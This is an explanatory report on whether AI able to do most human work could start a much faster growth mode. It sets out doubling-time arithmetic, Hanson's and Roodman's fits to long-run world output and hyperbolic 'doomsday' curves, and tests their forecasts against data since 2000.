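# Would transformative AI start a new era of much faster economic growth?

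## Doubling times and what a new growth mode would be

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AI that can do most human work would make the world economy grow much faster. The case that it might starts from history. The economist Robin Hanson estimated in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) that world output doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The growth rate rose more than fiftyfold at each transition. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to a few months.

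World output, or gross world product, is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, mentions a colleague who used the term for AI that pushes world growth to 20–30% a year. With that usage, the answer to this report's question is yes by definition. The open question is how much world output would change if AI could do most human work.

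### The arithmetic

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Set that equal to 2, solve for T, and the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. At low rates a shortcut works nearly as well: divide 70 by the percentage. (It fails higher up. At 100% a year the shortcut gives about eight months, and the right answer is obviously a year.)

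| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 |

The last column follows a suggestion by the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, to ask first how much richer people will be in fifteen years and then calculate the annual growth rate that implies. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in that time, which sounds like a lot. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

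People in the AI industry have seriously proposed most of the growth rates in the lower rows. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner for 30% "and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100% a year. The phrase could mean much less, since two doublings within a decade need only 15% a year. Moll and Imas's own baseline for advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years is 4–5% a year, which they already regard as massive.

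The conventional threshold for *explosive growth*, which Davidson puts at 30% a year for gross world product, is about ten times the present rate. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* restates this as a doubling every two to three years, and adds that even poor countries in their fastest catch-up growth have never reached it. The threshold concerns only speed, so an economy meets it whether its growth holds steady at 30% or keeps accelerating.

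### Whose output, and when

Hanson's fifteen-year doubling time is for the whole world economy in the later twentieth century. He wrote of a "current roughly 15 year doubling time" when he revised the paper in 2000. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output, and the one that ended in 1975 took fifteen years. The doublings just before and after it took twenty years each.

Growth was slower over the whole century, but how much slower depends on the data. Output in Hanson's series rose by a factor of 37 between 1900 and 2000, or a doubling every 19 years. *The Economist*, in a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish*, gives an average of 2.8% a year, or a doubling every 25 years. Part of the gap probably comes from how new kinds of goods are counted. Hanson used economic historian Brad DeLong's preferred series, which adds a bonus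 for goods that did not exist before. *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's figures without the bonus.

World output has since grown too slowly to double every fifteen years. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, as Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Doubling in 19 years requires growth of about 3.7% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates growth of 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1%, output would double in about 23 years.

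War in the Middle East partly explains the IMF's forecast of 3.1% world growth in 2026. The IMF estimates that blocked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz could take 0.9 percentage points off growth that year (Geng and Liu 2026, *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*), and it expects 3.4% growth in 2027. Even if the whole loss were added back, growth would be 4%, a doubling time of 18 years. The figure also depends slightly on how countries are weighted. The headline forecast weights them by purchasing power. World growth is lower at market exchange rates, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) uses in a separate table, because they give more weight to rich countries, whose economies the IMF expects to grow by 2.1% this year, compared with 3.7% for the rest.

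The 2% a year often cited in this debate is the growth rate of output per person in the United States, which has stayed roughly the same for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Roodman, starting from 1820, gets 1.7%. Economists use the United States to represent the frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. Total world output grows faster because, as Davidson explains, it also includes population growth and catch-up growth, the extra growth of poorer countries as they close the gap with the frontier.

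Confusing the two quantities leads to odd conclusions. World output has doubled in fifteen years before, but doubling American output per person in that time would require more than twice its average growth rate since the 1870s.

### Four paths

"AI will speed up growth" can mean at least four things, and we can tell them apart only over time. In the table below, output starts at 1 and would otherwise grow by 3% a year. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

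| Path | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 3% a year | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| One-time rise of 19%, spread over the first ten years | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Modestly higher rate: 4.7% a year | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| New steady mode: 30% a year, from a tiny start | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 39 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 | no value: infinite in year 33 |

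**A one-time rise in the level of output** makes the economy larger but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. In an illustrative calculation by Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), total output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up about half of the economy's inputs. Spread over a decade, that gain would raise annual growth from 3% to 4.8%, after which growth would return to 3%.

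**A modestly higher growth rate** persists, but for the first ten years nobody could distinguish it from the one-time rise by looking at output. By year 40, it has made the economy more than 50% larger.

Hanson's history would suggest a new steady **growth mode**, a long period in which world output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate, as it did under hunting, farming and industry. Fast-growing processes are common inside a slow economy, but Hanson points out that they nearly always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Computer hardware, for example, doubled every year or two for decades while world output grew much more slowly. Very rarely, a faster process changes the economy so thoroughly that total output comes to grow at the new pace. So a boom in AI sales, however steep, would amount to a new mode only if the AI sector kept up its speed after it had become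 most of the economy.

The row in the table is a simplified example of this. A new sector starts at one-thousandth of output and grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 3%. In year 10, total growth is still about 3.3%. The new sector becomes larger than the rest of the economy around year 30. Total growth then climbs towards 30% and stays there, with output doubling every 2.6 years.

**Hyperbolic growth** has no steady rate at all. The growth rate rises with the level of output, so each doubling is shorter than the one before. Roodman writes it as

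dy/dt = s · y^(1+B), with B > 0,

where y is output, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s · y^B, which goes up whenever y does. (With B = 0 the rate is just s, and growth is ordinary exponential growth.) The row in the table has B = 1 and s = 0.03. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3, the next 4.2, and so on, each half as long as the last. An endless series of halves has a finite sum, in this case 33.3 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before that date. *Hyperbolic growth* sketches a path of this general kind for the real world economy, with doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and half a year, while admitting to little idea of whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

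Output cannot actually become infinite, but that alone is not a reason to reject the equation. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) about models of AI capability, which use the same mathematics. Exponential growth also hits limits eventually, yet it still describes the early part of many processes well. Similarly, a hyperbola can fit a long stretch of growth better than an exponential does and stop fitting some time before the date when it reaches infinity, though we can't tell from the equation when that will happen.

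Ord also shows that the growth rate can keep rising without the level ever becoming infinite. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level, so that dy/dt = y · ln y, then y grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. Evidence that growth is accelerating is therefore not enough to show that it is hyperbolic.

In year 10 of the table, the two paths that later pull far ahead are still behind the other two. By year 20, the hyperbolic path and the steady 4.7% path have reached the same level, 2.5, but output on the hyperbolic path is growing at more than 7% a year. We would learn very little about which path the economy was on from a few years of strong growth, and more from a decade of rising growth rates.

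The top row is also possible. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all arrived after 1870, and none of them moved the United States off its 2% growth trend for long. Conversable Economist suggests that all of these inventions may have been needed just to maintain that trend. AI could be the next invention that sustains it.

### Three equations

Which of these paths AI would produce depends on what limits growth, and economists argue about that with a small set of tools.

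The *production function* relates output to the inputs that go into it. The commonest form is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technology and efficiency. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and economists often set it near one third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but with α at one third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. Davidson explains that if the number of machines keeps growing but the number of workers doesn't, every worker eventually has as many machines as they can use.

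Capital is an *accumulable input*, one that people can increase by reinvesting output. The added machines then produce more output to reinvest. In the standard model, this loop is too weak to sustain growth, because each extra machine adds less output than the last but wears out at the same rate. Long-run growth in output per person therefore has to come from A. Labour is not accumulable, since a richer country does not automatically get more workers. But if machines could do the workers' jobs, reinvestment would in effect add labour too.

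Where does A come from? The *idea production function* gives an answer. Ord sets out the version that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With R for the number of researchers, it is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

Here δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 allows for duplicated effort, so that doubling the number of researchers at one time less than doubles what they get done. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, or how strongly each advance makes the next one harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, that rate falls as A rises, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. If λ is 1 and β is 2, for instance, TFP growth of 1% a year requires the number of researchers to grow by 2% a year, indefinitely. Davidson notes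 that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for eighty years while growth in output per person has only held constant. AI that could do research would add to R, and the dispute is over whether R would then grow fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input or task can stand in for another. For two tasks of equal importance, done in amounts X₁ and X₂, a standard formula is

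Y = (½ · X₁^ρ + ½ · X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose both tasks start at 1, giving output of 1, and AI multiplies the first by 100 while the second stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises to about 30. If σ is 1, as in the production function above, it rises to 10. If σ is ½, it rises to 1.98, and no further improvement in the first task can raise it past 2. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the term *weak links* for the case where σ between tasks is below 1. A weak link is an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output however good the other tasks become. With σ at ½, even infinitely good AI in half of all tasks would double output once, after which output would grow only as fast as the other half improved.

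## Economic history fitted as a sequence of growth modes

The forecast of a new growth mode is based on curves that Hanson fitted to two million years of world output. Earlier researchers had fitted curves to population. Hanson was the first to use output over so long a span, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

### The data

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so economists have to estimate it. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, Brad De Long (1998) multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. Income figures existed only from 1820 on. Between then and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person (in 1990 dollars), and De Long used that relation to infer earlier incomes from earlier population growth.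 When he republished the paper in 2014, he wrote of this procedure, "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" (Equitable Growth's reprint of *Estimates of World GDP*). He also cited skeletal evidence that preindustrial people were short and badly fed, which supports the low incomes he inferred.

Before about 1800, growth in the output series almost entirely reflects population growth. In De Long's table, population rises 85-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1500, while income per person rises by a third.

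After 1800 a different assumption matters. De Long reckoned that three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth of output per person since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. Spread evenly over two centuries, this new-goods bonus adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth every year. With and without the bonus, the series gives these doubling times:

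| Period | With the bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 261 years | 261 years |
| 1700–1800 | 123 years | 123 years |
| 1800–1850 | 48 years | 92 years |
| 1850–1900 | 31 years | 45 years |
| 1900–1950 | 26 years | 36 years |
| 1950–2000 | 15 years | 18 years |

Hanson used the version with the bonus. He replaced De Long's three oldest points with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC, which left 54 points.

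### Four exponentials added together

Hanson's simpler model treats world output as a sum of terms, each growing at its own constant rate:

output = c₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Here t is time in years, each T is a doubling time, and each c sets that term's starting size. A fast term starts small and eventually outgrows the rest, like the new sector in the earlier example. Hanson chose the values that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. The average error was 1.8% with four terms, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola.

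The table below shows the result from the May 2000 text of the paper. Each "halving" cuts the doubling time in half, so 8.1 halvings mean growth about 270 times as fast.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Halvings since the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.2 | 8.7 |
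| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| ?? | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

The top row is not one of the four terms. Hanson added it for comparison, from fossil evidence on animal brains.

Hanson put question marks in place of a name for the mode that doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903. He suspected that the fit included it only to slow the transition from farming to industry. A simple calculation supports him. With only a farming term and an industry term that doubles every 15 years, industry would go from 10% to 90% of the total in about 97 years. But growth in De Long's series sped up from the sixteenth or seventeenth century until the late twentieth. The 58-year term covers the middle of that acceleration, and the fit is visibly much worse without it.

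The research group AI Impacts also found gradual acceleration, using a different test. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* counts an acceleration as abrupt if output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. The only cases it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify.

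### Three exponentials blended

Hanson's alternative drops the mystery term and lets each transition be sharp or gradual. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y with a constant-elasticity formula, the one used above for σ but without the weights:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a near zero stretches it out. The May 2000 results were:

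| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Halvings since the previous mode | Doublings of output | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

An industrial doubling time of 6.3 years looks wrong at first, since output has never grown that fast. It is the speed the model expects once the transition is over. Differentiating the formula shows why the two can be so far apart:

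growth rate = w · (rate of y) + (1 − w) · (rate of x), where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a).

Total growth is a weighted mean of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight w changes slowly when a is small. With Hanson's values, w takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from roughly 1806 to 2234, so on this account the world is still halfway between farming and industry.

Hanson read the powers as signs of how the modes interacted. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so one replaced the other quickly. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools.

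The two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit almost equally well, with the blended model's total squared error only 8.5% smaller. The historical data therefore barely distinguish between an industrial mode that has already reached its full speed and one that will eventually grow more than twice as fast, though the forecast depends heavily on the choice.

### Extrapolating to the next mode

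To forecast the next jump, Hanson assumed that the number of halvings at each transition is drawn at random from one fixed distribution, so the sizes of past jumps suggest how large the next might be.

| If the next jump matches | Four-term sum, from 15 years | Blended fit, from 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 0.05 years (3 weeks) | 1.3 weeks |
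| Farming to the 58-year mode | 1 year | – |
| The 58-year mode to industry | 4 years | – |
| Farming to industry | – | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson preferred the blended fit and called its estimate remarkably precise. The four-term sum gives a doubling time for the next growth mode of anywhere from three weeks to four years. The range extends to four years only because the unexplained term splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps. If those jumps are combined, growth sped up 57-fold from farming to industry, and another speed-up of that size would cut a 15-year doubling time to about three months.

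The headline number moved as the work developed:

- In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, announced a next doubling time of between one month and four years.
- The abstract had changed to "weeks, not years" by March 2000, when Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, circulated a revision. The May 2000 text keeps that wording.
- The October 2000 abstract has "days, not years", though Hanson adds there that the evidence suggests this only weakly.
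- A 2004 essay by Hanson, reposted to a mailing list by Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, gives seven to sixteen days.
- In 2008 Hanson restated the argument for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*: growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and output would double in somewhere from a week to a month.

The 2008 figures are slightly inconsistent. The article starts from the current doubling time of about 15 years, which gives three months and three weeks when divided by 60 and 250. Dividing six years by those factors gives roughly the article's range of a week to a month, so Hanson was probably still using the industrial doubling time from the blended fit, which the article never mentions.

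Estimates of when the next mode will begin vary much more than estimates of how fast it will grow. Hanson supposed that each mode ends after output has doubled a similar number of times, perhaps because a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. In the four-term sum, this puts the end of the industrial mode in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode it matches, or in 2162 if it matches the era of brain growth. The blended fit gives 1976 or 1996, or 2072 using the era of brain growth. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. Three of these ten dates had already passed when Hanson wrote, and he concluded only that a transition was likely within the next century.

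If a new growth mode began, there would be little warning. The 2004 essay gives an example of a transition as gradual as the industrial one, in which world growth is 6% in 2040, barely different in 2041, then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The extra growth roughly quadruples each year, so an economy three years from doubling annually would look nearly normal. This makes the forecast hard to refute in advance, because under the model growth stays ordinary until shortly before the change.

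Finney noticed a tension with another essay, in which Hanson had argued that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and that no single invention was likely to push it quickly into very fast growth. Hanson answered in general terms that machines able to do almost everything people do would be different, because people have always been the scarce input.

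### Two tests on later data

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the twentieth century with what happened. Output grew by a factor of 37. The four-term sum predicted 35. The blended fit predicted 22, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final industrial doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years, against 6.3 with all the data), and Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

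Part of the first model's success comes from De Long's bonus, which raises output by an extra factor of two over each century after 1800. The bonus grows at a steady rate, so a curve fitted to the nineteenth century includes it and extends it into the twentieth. In the series without the bonus, output grew by a factor of 18.7 between 1900 and 2000. A fair repeat of the test would refit the models to that series as well, and the result might be better or worse.

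The blended fit can be tested on data from after 2000, which Hanson could not have seen. In 2020, the fit weights farming and industry equally. Industry's rate is 11% a year with continuous compounding and farming's is close to zero, so the fit predicts output growth of about 5.5%, or 5.7% from one year to the next, with output doubling every 12.5 years. The same calculation for each year from 2000 to 2025 gives predicted growth that rises from 5.1% to 5.8%.

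For the actual record, IMF growth rates listed in DBnomics' *World*, part of a public database of economic statistics, compound to a factor of 2.02 between 2000 and 2019. The United Nations trade body UNCTAD puts growth at −3.2% in 2020, 5.9% in 2021, 3.1% in 2022 and 2.1% in 2023, the last two being early estimates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) gives an average of 3.5% for 2024 and 2025. Together these make output about 2.3 times as large in 2025 as in 2000. (If the early estimates are a full point too low, the factor is 2.4.)

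Hanson's data included the new-goods bonus and official statistics don't, so the comparison isn't yet fair. The third row below adds the bonus to the official figures at De Long's rate.

| | Output in 2025 (2000 = 1) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended fit | 3.8 | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Four-term sum | 3.1 | 4.6% | 15 years |
| Measured, with the bonus added | 2.8 | 4.2% | 17 years |
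| Measured | 2.3 | 3.4% | 20 years |

The blended fit overestimates growth by a wide margin, and the bonus would have to be nearly three times as large to close the gap. The gap was already there before the pandemic. From 2000 to 2019, measured growth plus the bonus was 4.5% a year, almost exactly the four-term sum's 4.6% and well below the blended fit's 5.4%. Growth in the IMF figures also slowed, from an average of 3.9% a year in 2001–2010 to 3.6% in 2011–2019, while the blended fit has it rising.

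The model Hanson liked less has the better record, although twenty-five years is a short time in a transition that supposedly takes four centuries, and growth was also slow for much of the period from 1900 to 1950. The forecasts of doubling times of days or two weeks depend on the other model. They start from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world shows no sign of approaching. If the industrial mode instead doubles every 20 years, as it has lately, the move from farming to industry was a 45-fold speed-up, and another jump of between 45-fold and 250-fold would bring the doubling time to between five months and one month. That would still be an astonishing change, but around ten times slower than the October 2000 abstract suggests.

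### How much two transitions can support

In this account, world output has gone through two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. In the blended fit, the time output takes to double halved 7.9 times in the first transition and 7.2 times in the second. The forecast looks precise because these numbers are close, but two numbers can easily be close by chance.

The two transitions alone are almost no guide to the size of a third. If we treat the halvings as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the range that should contain the next draw 95% of the time runs from −0.2 to 15.3 halvings. Starting from 6.3 years, the next mode's doubling time could then be anything from about seven years to less than an hour and a half.

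Adding the jump from brain growth to hunting (7.3 halvings) sharply narrows the range, to between 5.6 and 9.3 halvings, or a doubling time of between half a week and seven weeks. Nearly all of the precision therefore depends on the brain era, which is the weakest of the three observations. Its doubling time comes from two trends in the fossil record: the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these make the largest brain double every 34 million years. Hanson acknowledges that none of this is economic output. The trend also describes only the largest brains; according to the 2004 essay, the typical animal stayed about the same size while the range of sizes widened. It's unclear why the ratio of this doubling time to that of a human population should be a draw from the same distribution as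 the speed-up from farming to industry.

Hanson also chose the eras after seeing the data. In the 2004 essay, he extends the series back to the expansion of the universe, in which distances between galaxies double every ten billion years, and notes that brains grew about 300 times faster. This fits the regularity in speeds but breaks the one in durations, because the universe has barely completed one doubling, while every later mode completed at least seven. Someone looking for a chain of similar ratios has a good chance of finding one, because there are so many quantities to choose from in fourteen billion years.

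Even the hunting era provides less evidence than its length of two million years suggests. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million takes 8.6 doublings, and spreading them evenly over the period gives Hanson's figure of 230,000 years per doubling. Only one population estimate falls between those endpoints. If the same growth had taken 200,000 years, farming would have sped up growth 25-fold instead of 250-fold. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, regards most data from before modern times as extremely unreliable and thinks a one-off modern acceleration fits the evidence at least as well as a longer pattern.

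Hanson has since looked for support in archaeology. His blog post *Testing My Growth Model* argues that if transitions are alike, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the full speed of farming about 5,000 years ago, with no sudden leap in human abilities around 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden leap, but they don't match the blended fit well, because farming's weight in that fit rises from 10% to 90% in only about 2,400 years.

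Holden Karnofsky, who has written about AI and long-run growth, sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed. Even so, in *A note on historical economic growth* he calls Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. Hanson defends the forecast by arguing that a similar one made before either earlier transition would have sounded just as fantastic.

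Someone in the farming era could have used this method to forecast the next growth mode. In the blended fit, the doubling time had halved 7.3 and 7.9 times in the earlier jumps, so they would have expected the next mode to double output every four to six years. The mode that arrived has doubled output every 15 to 20 years at its fastest. The forecaster would have correctly expected an enormous acceleration but overestimated the new growth rate by a factor of three to five. The method also assumes that a transition will happen, so the forecast would have failed entirely if none had.

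## Other fits to the same history

Hanson's model gives each era its own growth rate. An older approach uses no eras and fits all of history with one equation, in which growth speeds up as the world gets bigger. Its most famous forecast was for 13 November 2026.

### The population curve that ended in 2026

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, looked for a formula for the growth of world population. They began with exponential growth and noticed what it leaves out, as Roodman explains. If two groups of people each grow by 1% a year, the two together also grow by 1%, so neither group has any effect on the other. Real people compete for land and copy each other's inventions. The authors therefore let the growth rate depend on the number of people, which gives the equation for hyperbolic growth:

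dy/dt = s · y^(1+B), with B > 0.

The earlier example of endlessly halving doublings was the case B = 1, but any positive B leads to infinity on a finite date. The easiest way to see this is to follow y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as y grows. Its rate of change works out to −s · B, which is constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line, a falling straight line hits zero on a definite date, and on that date y is infinite. The same algebra gives

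years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate),

and makes each doubling take 2^(−B) times as long as the one before.

Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that von Foerster and his coauthors had 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had B very close to 1. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the resulting curve as 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − year)^0.99, where 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen adds that the paper's own error bound was five and a half years either way.

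The date has passed, and the error bound doesn't help much. The curve gave about 205 billion people at the start of 2026, when the real population was a little over 8 billion. Even if the singularity came five and a half years late, the population would have to be doubling every three years by now. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, von Foerster never expected this. He thought social, biological or ecological limits would hold the population down, and his paper's subtitle describes only what would happen if the old pattern continued.

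Sources differ on when the forecast failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates population's departure from the hyperbola to soon after 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, says the formula worked until the 1990s. Both can be right, because the growth rate left the curve long before the total population did, and anyone checking only the total would have missed the change for thirty years. Willms notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, but by then the curve required growth of 3% a year, and actual growth was about half that.

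Researchers have fitted similar curves to output. The 2012 model describes world output from AD 1 to 1973 as a constant divided by the *square* of the years remaining until the singularity, which is equivalent to B = ½. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic series both gave a singularity date of 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the date as a change of regime, which may already have begun. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirmed the old population pattern, moved the singularity to 2030, and forecast that population will peak that year instead, much earlier than the United Nations expects.

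### Roodman's version, with luck included

Most of these fits draw a smooth curve and treat each data point's distance from it as error. Roodman built randomness into the growth process itself. He finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. In rough form, his equation is

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + ε.

Here δ is the constant rate at which productive capacity wears out, and it is negative in his fits. The last term, ε, is a random shock at every instant. Because growth depends on size, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds it up. The fit therefore produces a spread of possible dates with a long tail, along with a proper standard error for B. In principle, enough bad luck could also shrink output to the point where wear outpaces growth for good.

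In the version he mildly prefers, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the last. In half of the simulations that start from 2019 output, output reaches infinity by 2047. The model's probability that growth never explodes is about 10^−69.

That last number holds only if the equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong matters most. Under the equation, output by 2019 was so far above the danger level that only an extremely unlikely run of disasters could bring it back down.

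His other fits give a better idea of the uncertainty:

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BC, once a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BC, once a decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BC, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

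The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the data run to 2019 or stop in 2000. Adding the last nineteen years of data delays the predicted explosion by sixteen years. This is because, in the formula for years left, the number of years left stays the same if the growth rate does, so the predicted date moves one year later with each year that passes.

By the same formula, with B at 0.55 and 28 years left, output in 2019 should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. Actual growth averaged 3.6% from 2011 to 2019. On a path without shocks that reaches infinity in 2047, output would rise by 55% between 2019 and 2025 and reach double its 2019 level by 2028. On the growth figures used in the previous section, output rose by about 16% between 2019 and 2025. The pandemic accounts for part of the shortfall, but six years of growth at 3.6% would have raised output by only 24%.

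Roodman found signs of this in his own checks. Most observations fall near the middle of the range the fit predicts for them. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher within that range, and since 1960 it has been progressively lower. Purely random misses wouldn't follow this pattern. When he fitted the equation only to data up to 1700, it implied about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

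Because physics rules out infinite output, he looks for what the equation leaves out. It assumes that investment and invention happen continuously and take effect instantly, which is a harmless simplification when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. Correcting this keeps output from becoming infinite, but it could still become enormous, and he names AI as the most plausible cause. The equation also assumes that the share of output people reinvest follows a fixed pattern, whatever the circumstances, and it ignores physical limits on energy and resources. When he let production use up natural resources in a simulation, growth accelerated, resources collapsed, and output fell to zero.

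He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that this instability could send growth either up or down. He also argues that steady growth is what needs explaining, because a growth model in which every input depends on output almost never settles at a constant rate unless the modeler adds something from outside that grows at a constant rate. That is a fair point about models, but frontier growth has been steady, whatever the reason.

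Elsewhere in the paper and in a later online discussion, Roodman criticizes Hanson's sum of exponentials. Taken literally, it implies that the farming and industrial economies were already growing two million years ago but were too small to see. He objects that growth in the model depends on the date, when it should depend on the state of the economy. He adds that output could also reach infinity on a finite date under Hanson's logic. If the next mode doubles output in days or weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and be far faster again, and this would lead to infinite output if such modes kept coming without end.

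### What the old numbers can support

Hanson's and Roodman's fits are only as reliable as the early estimates they use. A population database used in climate research lists the uncertainty in its estimates as 1% for the year 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that this is partly because their authors copied and adjusted each other's work. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces one widely used set of figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

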